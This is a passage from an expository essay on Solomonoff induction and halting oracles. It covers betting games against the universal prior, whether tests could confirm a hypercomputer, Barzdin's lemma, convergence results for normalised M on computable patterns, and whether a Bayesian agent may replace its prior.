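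Dai anticipated the objection that the mistakes become too rare, and suggested a sequence whose runs grow more slowly. The length of each run, S(n+1), is the smallest number that no program of 100 bits or fewer can calculate from the earlier lengths. Dai pointed out that S(n+1) can't exceed S(n) by more than 2^101. The 0s arrive much more often, so the agent could give up a steady amount in every run without exceeding the limit on M's log loss. But Dai did not prove that it does. In runs of around 2^100 rounds, always betting on 0 also earns about as much as always betting on 1, so the comparison depends on details he left open.

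### Acting on probabilities one cannot calculate

Dai argued more broadly that a computable agent can use an uncomputable probability distribution to make decisions. The agent may be able to prove that one act has a higher expected payoff than another even if it cannot calculate either payoff.

Suppose an agent believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100). It can accept a sure payment of 1 or bet on 0, which pays BB(101) if it wins. The expected payoff of the bet is BB(101)/BB(100). The agent can't evaluate this ratio, but it should bet because it can prove that the ratio is greater than 1. An extra state always lets a machine write at least one more 1.

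In the Busy Beaver game, the winning strategy is a very short program. The human has an advantage because they can prove facts about whole strategies, while the agent using M chooses each bet by comparing M's current forecast with 2^(−100).

Demski doubted that beliefs like these could guide action, because they don't give a specific value for expected utility. Dai answered that choosing between two acts requires only comparing their expected utilities. He conceded that an agent will also face choices where it can't prove that either act is better. It would then need a theory for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai did not have one.

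Dai later recalled that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed something similar, the Gödel machine, which starts with a strategy and looks for changes that it can prove are improvements. Dai thought that a machine should also be able to adopt changes that are only likely to be improvements, since people can reason under mathematical uncertainty.

His other disagreement concerned the machine's fixed axioms about its environment, which he described as a generalisation of a Bayesian prior. According to Dai, Schmidhuber held that one can formalise all such assumptions. Dai replied that nobody knew how to formalise the assumption that the environment probably has a short mathematical description. If a Gödel machine's axioms leave out uncomputable environments, it may not be able to correct the omission, even though it can prove things about uncomputable functions.

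### An irreversible first move

In the games so far, a player's choices don't affect its later opportunities. Now suppose the player goes left or right in the first round, and this choice fixes its payoff in every later round. One side pays a dollar per round forever, and the other costs a dollar per round. The player has no evidence about which side pays.

Suppose an agent goes left with probability q ≥ 1/2. If right pays, the agent expects 1 − 2q dollars per round, which is zero at best, while a rival that goes right earns a dollar per round. After a million paying rounds, the agent expects to be at least a million dollars behind. If the agent is more likely to go right, the same argument works with the sides swapped. So no agent can stay within a constant of every rival in both versions of the game.

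The argument applies to M, to any other prior and to an agent with a hypercomputer, unless the hypercomputer can reveal which side pays. The rival wins because its fixed choice happens to suit the environment. Poland and Hutter describe a similar example in which an agent stays in heaven as long as it prays, but goes to hell forever if it curses once. They conclude that any algorithm without prior knowledge must fail.

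The standard definition of regret does not capture this failure because it compares the agent's choice in each round with the alternatives available after the agent's own earlier choices. Once the agent has taken the wrong side, every later choice has the same payoff, so it has no regret in those rounds. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the agent with a rival that follows its own strategy from the beginning. They use a game of this type to prove that, for any player, some environment makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

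Some environments allow recovery, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always scores better in a single round, but a tit-for-tat opponent copies the player's previous move. Minimising ordinary regret favours constant defection, while a player that tries cooperating for several rounds can discover that cooperation scores better over time. Poland and Hutter's algorithm makes this discovery possible by following each strategy it selects for increasingly long periods.

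Arora and colleagues bound policy regret in environments whose responses depend only on a fixed number of recent moves. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds and treats the block as a single round. With a fixed number of actions, its policy regret then grows at most in proportion to the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes an opponent with limited memory. The game with an irreversible first move falls outside these results because its payoffs depend on the first choice however long the game lasts.

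## Can an agent recognise a halting oracle?

The agent using M had no hypercomputer in the betting games. Four years before proposing those games, Dai (2005) told a story in *is induction unformalizable?* in which aliens offer to sell hypercomputers to Earth. The aliens claim that the laws of physics are not all computable, and that their sealed black boxes can determine whether any program halts, at a rate of one query per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so people prepare to spend their savings. But an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. Its universal prior gives zero probability to the existence of halting oracles, so it concludes that the sample's perfect record must be chance.

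Dai took this to mean that a universal prior does not fully capture our ordinary idea of induction, because people would stop rejecting uncomputable phenomena if they saw enough evidence for them. He added that a prior based on a more powerful computer would have the same problem with still more powerful devices.

The story assumes that tests could give people good reason to believe the aliens. This is defensible, although the evidence would never be conclusive. The story also assumes that an agent using a universal prior would attribute the box's record to luck, but that is false for M.

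### What tests can establish

Running a program can confirm the box's answer of "halts", but it can only refute an answer of "never halts". We can prove some "never halts" answers correct, such as those for programs that obviously loop, but no reliable proof system does this for every program that never halts. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it never halts.

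Logicians discussed a similar device on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in 2004. In *Crystal Ball Theory*, Friedman (2004) imagined a sealed ball that "Hyperaliens" had left in the Nevada desert. The ball accepts any Turing machine with at most 100 instructions and displays whether the machine halts. Its makers guarantee the first 1,000 answers.

The size limit makes this device less exotic than Dai's. There are only finitely many machines of that size, so an ordinary computer could store all the answers in a finite table, though nobody knows how to compile it. Taranovsky, in *On Hypercomputation*, argued that people could verify a limited device like this one. To verify an unlimited one, they would have to show that it still works on inputs with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

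Even the limited device raises a question about proof. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, Davis (2004) thought he could write a machine of about 100 instructions that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above two is not the sum of two primes. He asked whether anyone would accept it as a proof of the conjecture if the ball displayed that this machine never halts. Friedman replied that suitable experiments could make the ball's answer more convincing than anything we know in the sciences outside mathematics, even if we never learned how the ball worked.

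Chow answered with a second group of aliens, who warn that the first group are charlatans. The charlatans have monitored human mathematics and stored the right answer to every question that people can check. Finney (2005), replying to Dai's story, suggested a less elaborate rival explanation, that the aliens have merely found a fast algorithm for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Such an algorithm could find any proof of manageable length, so the box would be right whenever people could check its answer with a proof.

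To guard against stored answers, Friedman chose the questions at random. In the scenario, mathematicians agree on a family of statements, one for each 100-bit number, each true if and only if a certain small machine never halts. They draw numbers at random and offer prizes for settling the corresponding statements. Each prize takes about a century to win, and the solutions require some of the deepest mathematics ever done. After about 100 problems, the ball's answers all turn out to have been correct.

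This would be strong evidence about that family of statements. If the ball were wrong about 3% of them, it would pass 100 random tests less than 5% of the time. Passing would be weaker evidence about any statement outside the family, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because we would have to assume that the ball works equally well there.

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asked whether anyone could ever come to believe that a machine is a hypercomputer. He thought this a better question than whether one can be built. He worried that any finite set of observations fits both a theory on which the device works and one on which it doesn't. Ord (2004) asked him to imagine that the most powerful ordinary computers had checked a machine's answers for 1,000 years without finding an error, and that long-settled physics explained how the machine worked. Ord asked whether Chow would still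 not accept its answers.

Chow said that he would trust such a machine "at some level", but not in the way he trusts that 34 × 27 = 918, which a finite calculation verifies. He illustrated the difference with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC halts only if there is one. Suppose the machine reports that this program never halts. We might count this as evidence that ZFC is consistent, but someone who believes that ZFC is inconsistent would count it as evidence that the machine is faulty, and no finite test could show them wrong.

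Chow's argument rules out certainty that a box is a halting oracle, but not reasonable belief. As he acknowledged, no finite set of tests can establish that an ordinary computer would multiply every pair of numbers correctly either. He replied that people only rely on finite computations, which they can check one at a time. But people also believe general laws of physics from finitely many observations, and the claim that a box is always right is a general law of this kind.

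### Refuting a theory without deriving its predictions

Testing a law normally means working out what it predicts and comparing that with the data. Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* that this comparison can be possible even when the prediction can't be computed. Contrary to this result, Taranovsky later argued in *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis* that one can make the comparison only if one can compute the prediction, which would make an uncomputable theory hard to test at all.

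In their terms, a method refutes a theory with certainty if, whatever data arrive, it eventually rejects the theory when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. They constructed a theory that makes a definite prediction for every observation, and a program that refutes it with certainty. Yet no program can derive the theory's predictions, even with a halting oracle, or with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have a halting oracle, and so on for any finite number of steps.

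Their construction attaches to each prediction a number that makes the prediction easier to check. The same idea works for the alien box. Suppose it answers either "never halts" or "halts after exactly t steps", with t specified. If t is wrong, running the program for t steps exposes the error. If "never halts" is wrong, the program eventually halts, which exposes the error too. So if the box is ever wrong, a program that keeps running these checks in parallel will eventually detect an error, even though no program can compute all the right answers.

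Dai's box gives only yes-or-no answers, which are harder to test. If the box wrongly says that a program halts, the program runs forever, and running it never reveals the mistake. Kelly and Schulte proved that if there are only finitely many possible observations and a program can refute a fully specific theory with certainty, then a program can also derive the theory's predictions. No program can derive all of a halting oracle's answers, so no program can refute with certainty the claim that a yes-or-no box is a halting oracle.

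Kelly and Schulte proved that no program can settle permanently on approval in exactly the cases where the box is a halting oracle. A program can, however, keep returning to approval in exactly those cases. This checker goes through the box's "halts" answers in order, waits for each program to stop, and approves briefly when it does. If a program stops after the box has answered "never halts", the checker withholds approval forever. It also stops approving if the box wrongly answers "halts", because it then waits forever for that program to stop.

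Bayesian agents face a further difficulty. Conditionalisation requires an agent to give the claim that the box is always right zero probability as soon as the box gives a wrong answer, without waiting to see whether any program halts. If an agent could do this, and kept the claim's probability above zero as long as the answers were correct, we could use it to solve the halting problem. For each program in turn, we would check what probability the agent would give the claim after each of the two possible answers, and the correct answer would be the one that left it above zero. An agent can therefore update the claim's probability exactly as conditionalisation requires only if it has the power of a halting oracle itself.

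Kelly and Schulte concluded that Bayesian updating can hinder inquiry. Their program refutes their uncomputable theory whenever the theory is false, but no Bayesian agent whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can converge to the truth about it on every possible data stream. They add that such an agent does converge with probability one according to its own prior, and they leave readers to judge whether that is good enough.

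### Questioning two boxes at once

In the 2004 discussion, Chow accepted that people could use a short interrogation to check a more powerful machine's claim about whether a program halts within 10^100 steps. He doubted that any finite certificate could verify the claim that a program never halts.

Sixteen years later, *MIP∗ = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of interrogation to programs that halt after any number of steps. It showed how to turn any program into a game between a verifier, which is an ordinary computer with access to random bits, and two provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier sends each prover a question and checks their answers against each other. The provers cannot communicate during the game, but they can share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that no advance agreement can reproduce. If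 the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it never halts, they win at most half the time, so their chance of winning 20 games in a row is below one in a million.

*Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020) points out that the verifier's work depends on the length of the program and its input, not on how long the program takes to halt. Aliens who sold their boxes in pairs could therefore convince a buyer that a program halts even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. This would not establish that the boxes are oracles, because a prover with enough time could run the program. It also would not help the buyer check a "never halts" answer.

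In a companion theorem, *MIP^co = coRE*, Lin (2025) proved that provers with a more general form of entanglement can convince a verifier that a program never halts. In the usual model, each prover measures a separate part of a shared system, but here both may measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. The check Chow doubted is therefore mathematically possible, though as a conversation and not a written certificate.

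Lin notes that one known game could in theory distinguish the two models of entanglement, and so test whether nature contains the more general kind. But the game's sets of questions and answers have about 10^20 members, too many for an experiment.

If it does exist, it also undermines the check on "halts" answers. A known algorithm can eventually detect any game that provers with general entanglement cannot always win. If those games included the one for every program that never halts, the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some programs that never halt, these provers could always win the game meant to show that the program halts.

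Anyone who uses these methods must therefore already know what kind of entanglement the boxes share and that the boxes cannot communicate. A buyer who takes seriously the aliens' claim to know unfamiliar physics has less reason to be confident about either point.

### What M predicts

The Solomonoff predictor has to forecast the box's answers, whether or not it can verify them. Suppose we list all programs in a computable order and ask the box about each in turn, writing 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". If the box is an oracle, this sequence is uncomputable.

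M's probability for the first n correct answers shrinks towards zero as n grows, so M gives the whole infinite sequence zero probability. If it levelled off above zero instead, then beyond some point more than half of the remaining probability would stay on the correct answers forever. A program could then compute each further answer by adding up contributions to M until one continuation had more than half of that remaining probability, but the sequence is uncomputable.

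But M gives every finite stretch of answers a positive probability, as a commenter pointed out when Dai restated the problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. The commenter added that a record from an ordinary random process also shrinks in probability towards zero as it grows. Giving the infinite sequence zero probability therefore doesn't mean that M treats the answers as luck, because that depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink.

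They shrink very slowly, because a program can reconstruct the first N answers from just N and the number of the first N programs that halt. It runs all N in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. This is known as Barzdin's lemma.

Of the first 2^20 programs, about a million, the number that halt is between 0 and 2^20, so 21 bits are enough to record it. Another 9 bits can specify the exponent 20 in a code that marks its own end. With these 30 bits and fixed instructions for the reconstruction, a program can print all the answers, so M's total log loss on them is at most 30 bits plus a constant. Coin flipping loses 1,048,576 bits on the same answers. For the first 2^30 programs, about a billion, the limit on M's loss is only 40 bits plus the same constant.

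Dai's AI concludes that the record is pure chance. Under that hypothesis, the record has a probability of 2^(−1,048,576), while M gives it at least 2^(−30), up to a constant factor. After conditioning on the record, the chance hypothesis therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−1,048,546), so an agent that used M would reject it.

The essay *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* makes a related mistake in claiming that Solomonoff induction cannot reliably distinguish a halting oracle from a source of random numbers because both are uncomputable. M loses about one bit per answer on typical coin flips, but only tens of bits plus the constant over a million answers from the oracle.

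M can do this without any hypothesis that includes an oracle. For the first 2^20 programs, the mixture contains one hypothesis for each possible number of halting programs. If that number is too high, the hypothesis runs the programs forever without reaching it and never makes a prediction. If it is too low, the hypothesis stops running them too early and wrongly predicts "never halts" for the slowest programs, which the box's answers contradict when they reach one of those programs. The hypothesis with the right number gains weight. It is an ordinary program that compiles a finite table of correct answers, much like the one Chow's second group of aliens described. When the table runs out, hypotheses with larger tables replace it.

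Ignoring the constant, M therefore gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less for at most 30 of the first million queries. The constant matters early on, because if the reconstruction instructions take 300 bits, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement on coin flipping until there are more than 300 answers. At one query per hour, a million answers would take about 114 years.

The calculation also applies only to M itself. The hypothesis with the right number has to run until the slowest of the halting programs stops, and no computable function of N bounds how long that takes. A computable approximation to M would have to stop running many such hypotheses before they produced any output. If Dai's AI is an ordinary computer, it can only use such an approximation, so it might keep being surprised by the box.

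### Trusting a light in the sky

Yudkowsky considered a similar case in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He was replying to an argument that a mind without outside input cannot improve itself, because no closed system can solve the general halting problem. He granted that a light in the sky might flash the answers to halting questions, but argued that an observer who couldn't already solve such problems would not know the answers were true. The observer "must have just been constructed with faith in the light", and the light would have to happen to work.

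He supported this with a thought experiment. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its reactions. If it can imagine seeing the light and everything it would then conclude, how could actually seeing the light give it justified mathematical knowledge it lacked before?

One reply is that the system can imagine both a light that passes every test and one that fails, but it can't know which it will see until it looks. A thousand successful checks are evidence because they could have failed. Yudkowsky would answer that the observer still needs a prior that lets it generalise from those checks to the next case. It does, but so does anyone learning from experience. In the same essay, he describes the first minds in a simulated universe, who trust the standard axioms of arithmetic because those axioms have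 never produced a contradiction. If that justifies trusting the axioms, a long record of correct answers could justify trusting the light.

The calculation with M answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, because M isn't built to trust the light yet comes to predict its flashes with very few errors. But most of M's mathematical knowledge comes from its own unlimited computation. The light's million answers contribute roughly the 20 bits needed to identify how many programs halt. An agent that knew M's exact values could solve the halting problem without observing the light. It could add up the contributions of programs until the total came so close to M's value that no further short program could contribute, and so learn which short programs never would. The calculation with M therefore doesn't show how a computable observer, the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, could gain such knowledge.

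M's success also doesn't depend on the answers being true. If the light gave correct answers for the first 2^20 programs and reversed every answer after that, M would learn to predict the reversed answers too, with a few more bits of loss. M predicts what the light will do, so the truth of the answers matters only because it makes them follow a pattern that M can describe briefly.

A person who believes that the light is an oracle expects every future answer to be correct, while M gives that probability zero however long the record becomes. But the person may have no idea whether the next answer will be "halts" or "never halts", which M usually predicts with confidence. The person's belief becomes useful only once the answer arrives, when they can rely on it to decide whether to keep waiting for the program to stop.

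## Predicting other events from an oracle's answers

M can predict most of a halting oracle's answers, but an agent might also want to use an oracle to predict something else. Suppose a device outputs the digits of Chaitin's number Omega (Ω), the probability that a random program halts. These digits are uncomputable, and no program can distinguish them from random digits. If another event depends on them, can an agent learn the connection just by watching the device, while keeping Solomonoff's prior?

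The device's answers do little to improve M's predictions of another event unless that event is also uncomputable. M's hypotheses can run for any length of time, so they can already do any calculation that an ordinary program would eventually finish. The simplest test therefore uses two devices that emit the same bits. The first device supplies the odd-numbered bits of the sequence and the second supplies the even-numbered bits, so each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

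People have defended two opposite answers in informal discussions. Some argue that M would not predict further agreement between the devices, however often they have agreed, because none of its hypotheses generates the digits of Ω. Others reply that predicting from the first device's output is a computable strategy, and M does almost as well as any computable strategy. They conclude that after a limited number of matches, M must also start to predict that the devices will agree.

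The second answer is correct for this example if M is normalised, but the argument for it has a gap. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter remarked that every child would notice the repetition and soon predict the even bits perfectly, and asked whether Solomonoff's prior would do the same. Lattimore and colleagues settled the question in 2011, and reported that experts had failed to answer it for six years.

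### Strategies that forecast only some of the bits

The bound on log loss compares M with a forecaster that gives a probability for every bit. The strategy of trusting the first device gives no forecast for the odd bits, so we have to fill those in before we can apply the bound.

We could fill them in with coin flips, which gives a hypothesis that assigns each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and is certain of each even bit. Suppose its description length and the constant come to 50 bits. After a million pairs it has lost a million bits, so M has lost at most 1,000,050. But the bound limits only M's total loss. If M somehow lost only 900,000 bits on the odd bits, it could lose up to 100,050 on the copies and still satisfy the bound. Ω's randomness limits what programs can predict, but no program can calculate M's forecasts, so that randomness doesn't immediately rule this out.

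A better idea is to build a new hypothesis that uses M's own forecasts for the odd bits. M and the new hypothesis would then have the same loss on those bits, so any difference in their total loss would come from the copies. If M dominated this hypothesis, M's total loss on the copies would be bounded by a constant.

This method works in online learning, where a forecaster that sometimes abstains is called a sleeping expert. *Subsequence Induction (draft)* uses a standard algorithm for sleeping experts to build a predictor that competes with every sufficiently fast program on only the bits that program predicts. The probability the predictor assigns to what happened on those bits is always at least a fixed fraction of the probability the program assigns.

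The method fails for M because M's guarantee covers only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, and a hypothesis built from M's forecasts may not be one of them. Kusum shows that the method works for a version of Solomonoff induction based on a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle.

### Stopping a program at its first mistake

Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalised M learns the copies, using the theorem that also applies to the Busy Beaver game. The theorem requires a prediction rule that responds to every possible history, if only by abstaining, and that makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence without a mistake. The bits the rule doesn't predict can be anything.

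The proof uses the programs that print the history correctly and then print the wrong bit where the rule makes a prediction. M's error depends on the combined weight of these programs. Because the rule always responds, another program can check each one's output against the rule, bit by bit, and stop it at its first mistake. Each then produces a single finite string that ends with the mistake.

A program that prints a string and then stops has to specify where the string ends, which takes extra bits. The combined weight of all programs that print exactly x and then stop is about 2^(−K(x)). The faulty programs therefore have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−K) for the history followed by the wrong bit. Changing the last bit of a string changes its description length by at most a constant, so we can put the correct bit back. M's error is then at most a constant times

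2^(−K(x)) / M(x),

where x is the actual sequence up to and including the predicted bit.

The denominator, M(x), counts every program whose output begins with x, including those that print more. If the sequence is computable, M(x) stays above a positive constant while 2^(−K(x)) shrinks to zero. If the sequence consists of typical coin flips, M(x) is about 2^(−n) after n bits, but K(x) exceeds n by an amount that grows without limit, because the description must also specify the length. The ratio tends to zero in both cases.

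In an unpublished note from 2010, Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky showed that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the proof. Andreev and Kumok (2014) describe the result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*.

### Why normalisation matters

Without normalisation, M can fail to learn the copying pattern. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the one before it, but the probability M assigns to the correct copy does not approach one.

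They first build a string after which, according to M, almost certainly no more bits will come. They choose a number n and run a program that approximates M from below. Whenever the approximate weight of one continuation of the current string exceeds 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each step abandons more than 2^(−n) of the total weight, so they append fewer than 2^n bits. Neither continuation of the final string, z, then has a weight above 2^(−n).

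However, M(z) is much larger. A program that contains n can carry out this process and print z along the way, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). If n is 100, K(n) is at most about 13 bits plus a constant. The two continuations then have a combined weight of at most 2^(−99), while z has a weight of at least about 2^(−13). Ignoring constants, the probability under M that another bit follows z is therefore at most about 10^(−26).

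Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, choosing each to be extreme enough that the earlier bits cannot undo its effect, and then double every bit. For any program that prints part of the original sequence and then stops printing, another program prints the doubled version of that part but stops just before the last copy. M therefore assigns a fixed positive probability, infinitely often, to the next copy never being printed.

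M's probability for the correct copy still remains above a fixed positive number, and its probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible in comparison. M assigns the remaining probability to the sequence having ended, and normalisation removes it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov say the failure depends on how one defines M. They think it also occurs for some other universal semimeasures, but not for all.

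### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem doesn't establish how fast M learns a pattern. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the sum of normalised M's errors might be at most a constant times the rule's description length. The error at each position where the rule makes a prediction is the probability that normalised M assigns to the wrong bit.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in October 2026 that this is false, but they proved a bound on the squared errors. Their theorem requires a decidable pattern, meaning a program can determine whether any finite string fits it. If that program has k bits and every initial stretch of the sequence fits the pattern, the squared errors at positions where the pattern allows only one bit sum to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. They don't know whether a bound that grows more slowly with k is possible.

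The proof of the bound uses a game on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on strings, up to one unit in total. The weight on a string represents programs that break the pattern at that point. Bob sends up to one unit of flow from the root through the branches, which represents a hypothesis that follows the pattern. Both players can increase their amounts but never reduce them, just as a program approximating M from below can only raise its estimates. Alice tries to make her weights large relative to Bob's flow along some branch.

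Bob waits until some branch has C strings whose weights all exceed 1/C of his flow there. He then sends just enough flow down that branch to bring the ratio of weight to flow down to 1/C for one of those strings. This extra flow offsets C of Alice's weights at once, so he never needs more than one unit in total.

With slightly larger values of C, Bob can handle many thresholds at once. He ensures that, for every i, fewer than i(i+1)2^i strings on any branch have a ratio above 2^(−i). For example, fewer than 112,640 have a ratio above 1/1024. Strings with ratios between 2^(−i) and twice that contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2^i to the sum of squares, and these contributions have a finite sum. But they can contribute up to 2i(i+1) to the sum of the ratios, so this strategy doesn't keep that sum finite.

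Bob's flow is one of the hypotheses in M, and its description is about as long as the pattern's. M may be smaller than the flow by a factor of about 2^k, so the bound grows exponentially with k.

No other strategy would let Bob keep the plain sum finite. Andreev and Kumok had already found a winning strategy for Alice, and used it to show that the ratio 2^(−K(x))/M(x) can tend to zero along a sequence and still have an infinite sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov applied her strategy to patterns as simple as a 0 in every even position. For infinitely many lengths N, M's total error on some N-bit string that fits the pattern is at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². The total still grows slowly, never exceeding a constant times (log N)²(log log N)² for any fixed decidable pattern.

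### Rules that classify inputs

M learns faster when the pattern is a classification rule, which labels each input 0 or 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films may be very complex. Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives a weak bound here because the bound depends on the description length of the whole source, including the films.

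Their theorem on classification instead allows any sequence of inputs, but requires a k-bit program that computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit. The sum of M's squared errors on the labels is then at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, where the constant depends on the time limit. Doubling k from 20 to 40 multiplies this bound by about 18 and the bound for general patterns by nearly 18 trillion.

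The sum of the plain errors can still be arbitrarily large, even if the rule labels every input 0. This is because M also predicts the inputs. Each input bit shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well, and some sequences of inputs repeatedly favour hypotheses that are wrong about the next label.

We can avoid this by using a different universal mixture, whose hypotheses take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels. An input then no longer changes the hypotheses' weights, and dominance applies to the labels alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for any sequence of inputs, the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the description length of the rule. For a 1,000-bit rule, this is about 693 plus the constant. The bound holds without normalisation.

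### Halting answers from the digits of Omega

Now suppose the first device still emits the digits of Ω, but the second is a halting oracle. In each round, the first device reveals one more digit. The second device then receives a program with no more bits than the number of digits revealed so far, and outputs whether that program halts. The programs may come from coin flips, a person or any other source.

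The first n digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Ω is defined for programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A random program equals a given program p with probability 2^(−length of p), and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt.

To use the digits, an agent can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one halts. The total rises towards Ω, so it eventually reaches the number given by the first n digits. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and the total would exceed Ω.

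For example, suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 101, so Ω is between 0.625 and 0.75. If a one-bit program, a four-bit program and two five-bit programs have halted, the total is 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 0.625. Another halting program of three bits or fewer would bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω, so all the remaining programs of up to three bits must run forever.

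The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n, so the digits would be of little practical use to a person, but M's hypotheses have no time limit.

This procedure gives a rule for predicting the second device. The rule abstains while the devices reveal digits and receive questions, then works out the answer from the digits. But if the digits in a history were too high, the total would never reach them and the rule would run forever. Because the rule doesn't respond to every possible history, the theorem that covers the copies doesn't apply.

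A second theorem by Lattimore and colleagues allows a rule that runs forever on some histories, as long as it responds at every point along the actual sequence. As before, the rule must make infinitely many predictions on that sequence, all of them correct. The first device emits the true digits, so the rule always finishes and is always right. Normalised M's probability for the correct halting answer therefore approaches one.

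The proof needs only one change. The checking program stops a faulty program only after the rule has responded to every earlier stage of the faulty program's output. If the faulty program followed the actual sequence until its mistake, the rule will have responded at each of those stages, so the check finishes.

Without the digits, one could still run each program and predict "halts" if it stops. Neither theorem covers this rule, which gives no output, not even an abstention, if the program never stops.

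This answers the argument that M would predict as if the link between the digits of Ω and the halting answers were a coincidence. M's mixture includes hypotheses that treat the digits as coin flips and calculate the answers from them. The theorem shows that M eventually makes the same predictions about the answers as these hypotheses do, so M does not need a hypothesis that generates the digits.

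Without the first device, M can still predict most halting answers if the questions come in a fixed order. But its total loss keeps growing, because predicting the answers for longer programs requires hypotheses that contain more information about which programs halt. When the first device supplies the digits, one fixed rule works for programs of every length.

The benefit is clearest for the mixture that takes its inputs as given. If the inputs are the digits and the questions, the total error on the halting answers is at most the rule's description length times ln 2, plus a constant, however long the programs become. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's proof applies the rule only to inputs that actually arrive, so the bound holds even though false digits would make the rule run forever. Their bound on M's squared errors doesn't cover this rule, because that bound requires a program that can check any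 string against the pattern, including strings with false digits.

Predicting the digits of Ω from the second device's answers is easier than the reverse. Suppose the binary digits of Ω so far are 0.10. The next digit is 1 if Ω is greater than 0.625 and 0 otherwise. We can write a program that adds up the weights of halting programs and halts once the total passes 0.625. If the second device has already answered whether this program halts, that answer gives the next digit. The prediction rule looks up the answer in the history and abstains if it isn't there. Since the rule always responds, the bound on squared errors applies.

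### Unreliable devices

Suppose the second device gives the correct answer only 90% of the time and errs at random. Nobody has proved whether normalised M's probability for the correct answer approaches 0.9. The 2011 proof relies on stopping each faulty program at its first mistake, but when a pattern is probabilistic, no single bit shows that a program is wrong.

Lattimore and colleagues listed this as an open problem and expected it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think their positive result is unlikely to extend to probabilistic patterns.

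The post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* describes a simple case in which the odd bits come from a fair coin and an adversary chooses the even bits uncomputably after seeing all earlier bits. The question is whether M's forecasts for the odd bits approach one half. The adversary can't influence the coin, but it can choose even bits that shift weight towards hypotheses with bad forecasts for the next flip. Kusum proves convergence for the version with reflective oracles and leaves the problem open for ordinary M.

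The difficulty disappears if we take the inputs as given. Dominance then bounds the expected loss on just the unreliable answers, so the proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem still works. The questions and the digits of Ω can still come from any source.

### Choosing which questions to ask

These theorems apply to an agent that watches a sequence. Even if the agent chose the questions itself, the theorems' guarantees cover only its forecasts of answers to questions that someone actually asks.

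Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that uses M to model its own actions and observations as a single sequence. The agent's actions depend on M's forecasts and are harder to compute than any of M's hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

With normalised M, the agent learns to predict the responses of any deterministic environment that a program can simulate, whatever actions the agent takes. Without normalisation, some sequence of actions makes the agent fail to predict even an environment that just copies the agent's last action. These results don't show whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence, or whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments.

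An agent that must use resources to ask each question has to estimate the value of an answer before it asks. If it wrongly concludes early on that the second device isn't worth consulting, it may never ask again. It would then see only finitely many answers, and convergence theorems guarantee nothing about those.

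## Should a Bayesian agent replace its prior?

Suppose an agent that forecasts with M finds a working hypercomputer, a black box that has answered every halting question correctly so far. With the box, the agent could calculate forecasts that no program can produce. It considers adopting a new prior that gives half its weight to the old prior and half to the hypothesis that the box always answers correctly. Dai first thought that the agent isn't allowed to do this, because "a Bayesian isn't supposed to change his prior".

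An agent that follows this rule can still change its mind. Evidence changes its posterior, the probabilities it assigns given what it has observed, but the function that assigns a posterior to each possible body of evidence stays fixed.

The agent with two biased coins follows the rule when two 1s raise its probability for H from 1/2 to 4/5. It would break the rule if it saw 010101… and then gave alternation a positive probability, because its prior gave that hypothesis probability zero. The agent with the box would break the rule in the same way.

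### Bets that lose money whatever happens

In 1973, Paul Teller published the philosopher David Lewis's argument for the rule. The argument uses a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that together lose the agent money whatever happens, even though the agent considers each bet fair when making it.

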